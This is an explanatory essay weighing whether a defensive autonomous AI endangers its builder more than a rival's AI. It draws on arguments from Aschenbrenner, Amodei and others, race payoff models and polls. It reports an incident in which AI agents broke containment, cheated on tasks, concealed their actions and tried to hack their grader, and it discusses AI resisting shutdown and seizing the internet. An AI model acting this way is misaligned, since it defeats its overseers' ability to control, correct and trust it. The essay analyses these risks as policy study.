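# Whether a Defensive Autonomous AI Endangers Its Builder More Than the Threat It Counters

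## The case for building autonomous AI as a defence

A defensive autonomous AI is an AI system that a state or company (the builder) says it is building to protect itself against the AI of another state or company (the rival). The usual justification is that the rival will develop such a system whatever anyone else does, so holding back would only let the rival get it first.

In American politics the rival is nearly always China. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China had already recommended that the government race to advanced AI with a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and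 the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

### The basic terms

Autonomous AI pursues goals over many steps without a person approving each one. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question about network security, an autonomous system that an administrator tells to keep a network safe might search the machines for flaws, write repairs and install them overnight. Much of the debate concerns far more capable systems. Rendall and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and artificial superintelligence as AI far more capable than that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

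Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims its builder did not intend. A widely cited example in late 2026 was that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents acting together. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin describes how the agents organised themselves to break out of a contained environment, cheated on the tasks OpenAI had set and concealed what they were doing. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, adds in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to the task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. The agents pursued the score instead of doing the tasks as OpenAI had intended.

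Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, confine or shut down a system. Martin writes that OpenAI "effectively lost control" of its technology in the Hugging Face incident, but the damage was small, and a lasting loss of control is the larger worry. Amodei gives the example of a more capable swarm that takes over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Switching off one data centre would do little to stop it, because copies would keep running elsewhere.

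A decisive advantage is a lead in AI large enough to let its holder overpower all others. As Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?*, one country may lead by having the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems, while another leads by having AI at work in more factories and vehicles. The lead that matters for defence is a gap in a particular capability that changes what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks that the other side can neither detect nor repair. If the rival holds a decisive advantage and keeps control of its AI, it can dominate the builder, that is, gain lasting power over it.

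The last term, Nash equilibrium, comes from game theory and means a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own. Suppose two companies, a builder and its rival, each choose between racing (developing at full speed) and holding back (slowing or stopping for safety). The numbers below are invented. The first in each cell is the builder's payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
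|---|---|---|
| Builder holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Builder races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the builder gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the builder gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The builder does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for the rival, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Martin judges that the leading American AI companies see their own position this way, and that none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not exploit it. Amodei described the same problem between countries in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025. He said that if the United States and China were neck and neck at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing.

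The result depends on the payoffs. If the payoff when both race is lowered from 1 to −1, because two hurried projects make a disaster likely, the builder does better to hold back even if the rival keeps racing. Much of the argument over defensive AI is about which of these tables resembles the world.

### Three threats a defender may have in mind

People who speak of building AI "for defence" can mean protection against quite different things.

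One threat is a rival that controls its AI and uses it for domination. The system obeys the rival, so the danger to the defender comes from the orders the rival gives it. The defender then reasons much as it would in ordinary military competition, and aims to match the rival's system, deter its use, or build one first.

A rival may also lose control of its AI. The rival's intentions would then matter very little, since a friendly country with a careless laboratory could cause the same harm as a hostile one. Rendall and colleagues describe this risk in terms of "anarchy", which in international relations means that no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy headed by itself, but a superintelligence that escaped control might take that place instead. Building an equally powerful AI is doubtful protection against this. The builder's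 AI would have to help stop the rival's project before it went wrong, or be able to contain whatever escaped.

A defensive AI could also counter a rogue AI already at large, a misaligned system that no one controls any longer and that runs on machines whose owners may not know it is there. Because this system already exists, nobody can win a race against it, and there is no government behind it to sign a treaty. Defenders need the means to find and remove it. Amodei appeals to this kind of use in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls well-directed AI systems likely to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Software that detects intrusions and cleans infected machines could be useful here without being the most powerful autonomous AI in the world, which a builder who fears domination has a reason to want.

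A single project may defend against all three threats, but an argument that works for one of them does not carry over to the others. A hostile government that would misuse an obedient superintelligence is dangerous if it succeeds in building one, while a government with careless laboratories is dangerous because it may fail to make its superintelligence obedient.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead

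Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in AI in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his online series *Situational Awareness*. In June 2024, he rated Chinese models as at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. His judgements of Chinese industry are now out of date, but the structure of his argument is still relevant.

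The case starts with military power. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as an example of what even a modest technological lead does in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and time to entrench it. The American-led coalition, with equipment some twenty to thirty years ahead, destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner estimates that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI began to improve itself very quickly. He thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons,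 because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors. How much power a lead would give is disputed.

Aschenbrenner next argues that China can compete. It could already make chips that he estimated were only two to three times worse value for money than Nvidia's equivalent, and in a decade it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could steal any algorithms it lacked, given the poor security of American laboratories. It could also steal a finished model and then push ahead with less caution than the Americans.

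On this view, losing would be intolerable because it would be permanent. Earlier dictatorships fell to coups, revolts or foreign enemies. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with machines that never mutiny, and could test every citizen for loyalty. Aschenbrenner says he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions, but argues that the stakes are too high to rely on their being good.

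He also argues that a treaty would not solve the problem. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he says, because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating and building some more. If a few months' lead in AI decides everything, both sides know that cheating would let them win. He thinks the United States should offer China a deal only once it is clear that the United States will win. The deal would offer noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for rules on safety and against proliferation.

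Aschenbrenner expects serious trouble in controlling superhuman AI, including the builder's own. He thinks the builder might need to delay by six months at a critical moment, or turn a large share of its computing power over to safety research. A two-year lead would allow this. With a two-month lead there would be, in his words, "no margin at all for safety", and the United States would almost certainly race ahead anyway; even a narrow win would probably be a pyrrhic victory. At its strongest, then, the argument supports building only with a long lead, and Aschenbrenner describes building in a close race as extremely dangerous. The case also depends on whether a builder with a long lead would in fact use it for safety.

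### Amodei's two warnings

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) is an unusual defence of building AI because most of it is a plea to slow down. Amodei presents Anthropic's strategy as a middle way. In his view, not building AI would forgo benefits such as cures for major diseases, or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless.

Two developments had convinced him that the pace was now wrong. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He warns that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm as misaligned as the one in that incident but more capable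 could seize the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He says similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he does not treat this as one company's failure.

Amodei's remedy has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the ongoing access of an employee, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would prevent this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified. The plan does not require halting research. When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought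 it made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn this from current models, and he believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies may slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian states allows. By this rule, a builder twelve months ahead could delay by at most twelve months, and a builder with no lead could not delay at all. Amodei therefore also wants to lengthen the lead over China by denying it advanced chips and chip-making equipment and by tightening security at American companies. Anthropic makes the same case in its policy paper on two scenarios for 2028, which says democracies have a substantial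 lead in computing power, partly because of export controls.

Amodei's argument for the limit, which Bauschard reproduces in full, is that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He says projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. If those projects escaped the risks, he says, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The argument gets its force from treating the rival as dangerous whether or not it keeps control of its AI.

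The first branch counts against the rival only if the builder is more careful. Shultz flatly denies that it is, citing OpenAI's admission that September of six more cases of concerning behaviour by its models, and adds that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while treating the same technology in China as an obedient instrument of the state. The quoted passage does not quite contradict itself, since its first branch is about misalignment. It is fairer to say that Amodei fears escape on both sides but trusts one of them to manage the risk.

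He is open about that trust in the November essay. He calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also says his strategy is to set an example that competitors will have to follow, not to rush out safe AI before others can finish unsafe AI.

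### The dispute in late 2026

By the end of 2026 hardly anyone in the debate denied that both dangers existed, but people disagreed about which mattered more. Martin reports that within a day of Amodei's September essay, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with its call to slow down, though he doubted that they could do so under pressure from competition and the stock market. President Trump answered that whoever wins AI wins, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with him. Rendall and colleagues replied in October that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes similar reasoning in China. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, wrote that other companies' models would advance even if he slacked off,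 so he had no choice but to join the arms race. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Governments took some first steps, including a hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

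Slowing down by six weeks would use up only a small part of any meaningful lead, and the builder would still be developing the system. That system may deter a rival, pre-empt a careless one or help to track down a rogue AI. It may also become impossible to shut down, and critics contend that in a race this danger can exceed the ones the system was built to counter. Under what conditions does the defence add more danger than it removes?

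## The argument that the defence is worse than the threat

The case against defensive AI has four premises:

1. A builder that races puts less time and effort into safety than one that does not.
2. With less safety work, the builder is more likely to lose control of its system.
3. A system that escapes control harms its builder as well as the rival.
4. The danger that the defence adds in this way is greater than the danger it removes.

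If all four are true, the builder would be safer without the defence. The argument fails without the fourth, because the first three show only that the defence has drawbacks, as most defences do.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) and an October 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues make the fullest case. All three are mainly about the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the three are not fully independent.

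### How racing would endanger the builder

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI sooner than others. They take it to involve giving up some safety for speed, which makes the first premise close to true by definition. The premise therefore does not cover a builder that develops the same system slowly. Aschenbrenner's ideal builder, which has a two-year lead and uses part of it for safety, is not racing in this sense.

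Faster development adds to the danger partly by leaving less time for safety work. If racing doubles the speed of development, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it for safety work, before a more capable one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs powerful models, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. This may be true of progress per year, but the argument concerns how much safety work researchers have done by the time AI reaches a given level of capability. A builder could make up for the lost time by putting more people and machines on safety, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to discourage this.

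Racing can also make existing safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which make people safer only if the builder acts on the results. If a test shows that a new model deceives its overseers, a builder with time to spare can withhold the model and look for the cause, but one that is only a month ahead of its rival may decide not to risk the delay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the ability to stop or slow down "capability restraint", and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race weakens it.

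Rendall and colleagues add that developers who neglect safety may get to AGI first, because it is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. Developers will also disagree about what is safe, and if four of them wait while a fifth goes ahead, the fifth decides the outcome for everyone. This is a good reason to fear races in general, but a weaker reason for a careful builder to drop out, since the careless developers would still be there.

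The third premise depends on how capable the system is. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents damaged another company, but a country that built a superintelligence would have no special protection from it. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence could harm people without being hostile, simply by using up resources they need, much as someone building a dam floods an anthill. It would also have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

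A defensive purpose may make an AI more dangerous. In discussing deterrence between AI powers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a system that has to prevail over a powerful adversary has strong incentives to seek power, and that its designers have reasons to encourage this. They are unsure how much risk this adds, because states would train their AI to favour their own side anyway.

### The Manhattan Trap

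Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence also make the race dangerous. They accept that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, and claim only that the risk is much higher if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage than if it does not.

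The defence could do more harm than the threat because a system able to defeat every rival's armed forces could also defeat its builder's. The argument also concerns how likely the builder is to lose control. To give a state a decisive advantage, its AI must outclass all other advanced AI at that moment, as well as existing armies. This is most plausible if AI improves extremely fast, perhaps because it does its own research, since otherwise rivals would keep up. But very fast improvement leaves little time to develop new methods of control when the old ones stop working. A supporter of racing therefore cannot consistently assume a sudden leap when estimating the value of winning and gradual progress when estimating the danger.

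A builder might still get ahead without a leap, for example by denying its rival advanced chips, as Amodei proposes. Katzke and Futerman think this is less likely to produce a decisive advantage, because the rival would see that it was losing and could steal the technology or attack, and because gradual advances tend to spread across borders. They may be right, but their point about likelihood is weaker against Amodei's plan than against a sprint, while their point about severity applies to both.

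Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first accept the assumption of a decisive advantage, but later question it. They suggest that a state might need a lead of many generations of AI, not one, and that rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. If so, the builder has less to fear from coming second. A runaway system might also be less dangerous, because other AI systems of similar strength could oppose it. Doubt about the decisive advantage therefore weakens both the case for building the defence and part of the case against it.

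Loss of control is one of three dangers described in the Manhattan Trap paper. A short version, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), presents them as successive barriers. The state must first avoid provoking an attack by a nuclear-armed rival, then keep control of the system under time pressure, and then stop the few people in charge of it from using it to take power at home. If a state had an 80% chance of passing each barrier (an invented figure), its chance of passing all three would be about 51%.

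Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that appears harmless. Still, they think a government that saw a rival's AI improving explosively might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead to work on safety. The plan would work only if China did not attack first and the American government wanted to use the lead this way, and they see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

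### When the rival races anyway

Katzke and Futerman, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back if the other does, but race if the other races. The payoffs below are Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's, with the builder's first in each cell. Only their ranking matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Builder holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
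| Builder races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are two Nash equilibria, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, because either both sides hold back or both race. Both prefer mutual restraint, and they can maintain it as long as each has enough confidence in the other. Katzke and Futerman argue that the worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the more a state can doubt the other side before it does better to race.

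In the right-hand column, where the rival races, the builder gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Katzke and Futerman rank the payoffs in the same order. So even in the critics' own tables, which favour a treaty, building is the better choice against a rival that is certain to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that, once the rival is racing, most of the danger exists whatever the builder does, so joining in adds only a little risk and greatly reduces the chance of domination. They take no stand on whether a builder should race if its rival is certain to. In a footnote, they say that dangers such as human extinction may be much worse than a rival's decisive advantage, which would make the case against racing stronger than their table shows. Their main answer is that no rival is certain to race, and that a builder's own racing makes the rival more likely to race.

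These arguments show that both powers would do better to stop together, but they do not establish the fourth premise for a builder that has to decide alone. Establishing it requires comparing the danger from the defence directly with the danger from the threat.

### The break-even comparison

Let ΔC be the amount by which building raises the probability of loss of control, whoever's system it is that escapes. Let ΔD be the amount by which building lowers the probability of domination. The defence is worse than having no defence when

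ΔC × (loss from loss of control) > ΔD × (loss from domination).

Equivalently, if ΔC is above zero, the defence is worse when loss of control is more than ΔD/ΔC times as bad as domination. This comparison assumes that the two disasters cannot both happen. It leaves out the cost of the project, its peaceful benefits, and the dangers of war and of a seizure of power at home.

Here is an example with invented probabilities:

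| | Loss of control | Domination | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder abstains | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Builder builds | 20% | 15% | 65% |

Building raises the risk of loss of control from 10% to 20% and lowers the risk of domination from 30% to 15%. A builder that considers the two disasters equally bad should build, since its total risk falls from 40% to 35%. But building is worse than abstaining if the builder considers loss of control more than 1.5 times (15/10) as bad as domination. If it considers loss of control three times as bad, and domination counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.60 if it abstains (0.10 × 3 + 0.30) and 0.75 if it builds (0.20 × 3 + 0.15). Building then has the higher expected loss even though it gives the builder a better chance of escaping both disasters.

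A builder that abstains still faces the 10% risk in the first row, because the rival's system may escape too and harm it. Building the defence raises the risk to 20%, so only the additional 10 points count against it. Critics who cite the full 20% overstate the danger of building the defence, while supporters who say that the risk exists anyway ignore the half that the builder would add.

Now suppose that the rival is careless, and that its system is more likely to escape if the builder leaves the field to it:

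| | Loss of control | Domination | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder abstains | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Builder builds | 20% | 15% | 65% |

Building now lowers both risks, perhaps because the builder's more careful project is likely to finish first. It is therefore the better choice, however bad one thinks losing control would be. Amodei assumes a situation like this when he warns about careless Chinese projects.

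Even this result can change if the rival responds to what the builder does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the careless rival would also stop if the builder did, and that both dangers would then disappear. Building still carries a 20% risk of loss of control, but abstaining now carries only 12.5%, and the risk of domination is 15% either way. Building is therefore worse, however bad one thinks each loss would be. In this example, whether restraint makes a rival less likely to race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim, matters more than a few points of technical risk.

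Katzke and Futerman give an example in which building is the better choice. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or a decisive Chinese advantage. Katzke and Futerman count these two outcomes as equally bad, so the United States builds. If the whole 20% is Chinese advantage, the break-even ratio is 2, so someone who thought loss of control more than twice as bad would abstain. If at least half of the 20% is loss of control, building does not increase that risk and is better however the two outcomes are weighted. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show why a state might accept a danger to all humanity, not to recommend racing. They go on to argue that an agreement would be better than either choice.

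### Better dead than Red?

People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about whether the defence is worth having, because they may disagree about how bad each disaster would be. Formal models of races represent this judgement with a number called enmity, which is 1 if the rival's safe success is as bad as disaster and lower if it is less bad. The break-even ratio of 1.5 in the first example corresponds to an enmity of about 0.67.

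Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The three recall that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that similar reasoning could lead officials in an AI race to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

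Taken literally, the slogan means that domination is worse than death. But an official could accept a large risk without believing this. Suppose she thinks loss of control is three times as bad as domination, but is certain that her country will be dominated if it doesn't build the defensive AI and won't be if it does. By the break-even rule, she should accept up to 33 percentage points of additional risk of losing control. Pessimism about the rival can therefore lead to the same gamble as an extreme hatred of defeat, and it may be easier to correct because it is a belief about facts.

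Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare several powers gambling in this way to "global Russian roulette". If five states each accepted an independent 10% risk of a worldwide disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 41%, though each government might think it had accepted only 10%.

When the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. For Compton, almost no reduction in the risk of domination could justify an added risk of extinction. Katzke and Futerman quote his remark but call the position extreme and do not rely on it. They assume instead that a state concerned only with its own survival counts extinction and complete subjection to an enemy as equally bad, because it would not survive either.

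For people rather than states, there are good reasons to think extinction is worse than foreign domination. Extinction would kill everyone, including the citizens of countries with no part in the rivalry, and prevent any later generations. People under a foreign dictatorship would at least be alive, and might one day be free. Aschenbrenner fears that AI could make a dictatorship permanent, which weakens the hope of freedom but does not make the two outcomes equal. However, not every loss of control over an AI would cause extinction, and a temporary one could be much less bad than lasting domination.

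Leaders may weigh the losses differently from the people they govern. A foreign conqueror is likely to remove a country's leaders from power, and may imprison or kill them, while many ordinary citizens might live much as before. Leaders might also gain from success in ways the public would not. For example, a leader could use a superintelligence to take power at home, which other citizens would regard as another form of domination.

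When a company loses to a rival, it usually loses customers and investors, which is a much smaller loss to society than to the company. A worldwide disaster would also destroy the company, but most of the harm would fall on people who own no part of it. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore give too much weight to being beaten. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which, once the market is larger than a critical size, competing firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A company's decision to race is therefore poor evidence that it expects the result to be good, even for itself.

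Citizens appear more cautious, at least in the United States. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Gallup found that only 9% of adults wanted the government to put speed first if this meant fewer rules on safety and data security, while 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep the rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority also chose stricter rules in an April 2026 survey that mentioned the possible loss of America's lead.

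RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans feel strongly about keeping an edge over China. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 43% called it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important. None of these polls measures the ratio used in the break-even rule. Respondents were choosing between rules and speed, not between extinction and foreign rule, and some may want stricter rules to protect jobs or personal data. Still, the answers suggest that many people would accept some risk of falling behind in return for more safety.

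Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) provide the best comparison across countries in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, showing them pairs of invented policies and asking which they preferred. People chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first, and the result was similar for policies about AI in warfare. The preference for safety was weaker among respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs, the group from which most decision-makers come. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. The critics' preferred alternative to racing is an agreement between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, but respondents in those countries were the least keen on international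 regulation. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

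## How enmity reduces safety in the race-to-the-precipice model

In a race, fear of defeat affects the risk of losing control, because a builder that dreads its rival's victory has more reason to cut safety to win. The break-even comparison, which weighs the harm of defeat against a given risk of losing control, leaves this effect out. The best-known model of the effect comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *AI & Society* published it in 2016, and several later models extend or challenge it.

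### The set-up

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely and each team's number independent of the others'. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.

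Once a team wins, only its safety level, s, matters. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

Enmity (e) ranges from 0 to 1. At e = 0.4, a team regards another team's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

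Capability and safety are measured in the same units, so μ determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 0.4, the most capable team possible is only 0.4 ahead of the least capable one, while any team can gain a full point by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 4, the gap in capability can be as large as 4 points, and recklessness can make up for at most one of them.

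Suppose team A has a capability of 0.3 and a safety level of 0.6, while team B has a capability of 0.2 and a safety level of 0.4. A scores −0.3 and B scores −0.2, so B wins although it is less capable, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With enmity at 0.5, B's expected payoff is 0.4 and A's is 0.2.

Team A would have done better to take fewer precautions, and Team B might then have wanted to take even fewer. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, which they suggest teams might reach by making a series of small cuts to their precautions in response to each other.

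### When no team knows its capability

In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they were writing, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Because all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others keep theirs at s.

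1. The team's score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Winning has an expected payoff of s, and losing to an equally safe team has one of (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × es/μ.
3. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway. If it does win, its chance of causing a disaster is now ε higher, so the cut has an expected cost of ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives **s = μ/(en)**.

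If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). For two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, the safety level is 0.4/(0.5 × 2) = 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%.

Enmity comes in at the second step. If both teams in this example started at a safety level of 0.8, each would gain 0.5 × 0.8/0.4 = 1 for each unit of safety it gave up and lose only 0.5. Both would keep cutting safety until they reached 0.4, where the gain also falls to 0.5. With half the enmity, the gain at 0.8 would already equal the loss, so neither team would have a reason to cut.

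The race leaves both teams worse off. Each has an expected payoff of s(1 − e/2), the average of s for winning and (1 − e)s for losing, which is 0.3 in the example. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have had an even chance of winning, but its expected payoff would have been 0.75.

### When teams know more

Armstrong and colleagues next suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not anyone else's. The equilibrium safety level is then s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

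Suppose two teams each set safety at the same fixed fraction k of capability, so that a team with capability x has a score of (1 − k)x. The more capable team then always wins, and a team with capability x wins with probability x/μ. If it lowers its safety by ε, it overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − k) more capable, which raises its chance of winning by ε/((1 − k)μ). Each extra win is worth e × kx, while the added risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by ε × x/μ. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives k = 1/(1 + e), which is the formula above with n = 2.

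With two teams and enmity e = 0.5, each team sets its safety at two thirds of its capability. The winner's capability averages nμ/(n + 1), or about 0.27 when μ is 0.4, so its safety averages about 0.18 and the probability of disaster is 82%. In general, the probability of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), as long as μ is below en − e + 1.

In the last version, every team knows every team's capability, and the result depends on Δ, the gap between the most capable team and the next. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to set its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth at most s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worthwhile if s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, so the leader can choose s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

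A leader that is 0.1 ahead can therefore maintain a safety level of 0.2 if enmity (e) is 0.5, but only 0.1 if enmity is 1. The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1), or about 0.13 in the example. At an enmity of 0.5, this gives an average safety level of 0.27 and a 73% probability of disaster. As long as μ is below e, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

The race is safest when nobody knows anything, although later models qualify what Armstrong and colleagues found about information.

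### Enmity, more teams and the value of skill

The table below applies their formulas to the example, changing one thing at a time. The percentages are probabilities of disaster.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.4 | 60% | 82% | 73% |
| Enmity falls to 0.25 | 20% | 79% | 49% |
| Enmity rises to 1 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| Five teams instead of two | 84% | 89% | 87% |
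| μ rises to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

More enmity raises the risk in every case, but by very different amounts. With no information, halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the risk by two thirds. With private information, the same reduction hardly lowers the risk, which is still 73% under the formula as enmity approaches zero. This is because the weakest teams almost never win, so they give up almost nothing by cutting safety. A slightly stronger team would then lose to them unless it cut safety too, and it would rather win than leave the AI to a team that takes fewer precautions. The same reasoning applies to each stronger team in turn.

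This persistent risk depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model for two states by adding luck, so a higher score makes victory more likely but not certain. In their version, states with private information choose complete safety as enmity approaches zero. They find that higher enmity never raises safety and often lowers it, whatever the states know about each other.

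Emery-Xu and colleagues also distinguish two sources of enmity. The first is an existing rivalry, like that between the United States and Germany when the Americans built the atomic bomb. The researchers presume that the American government would have accepted less risk if its competitor had been Britain. The second is a technology so powerful that losing the race would endanger even a state with no particular enemy. A race for a new fighter jet should involve little enmity of this second kind, even between bitter rivals, because the loser is only slightly worse off. Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead combines both sources, because he distrusts the Chinese government and expects superintelligence to decide everything. These beliefs make the defence seem necessary, but in the model they also make the race for it more dangerous.

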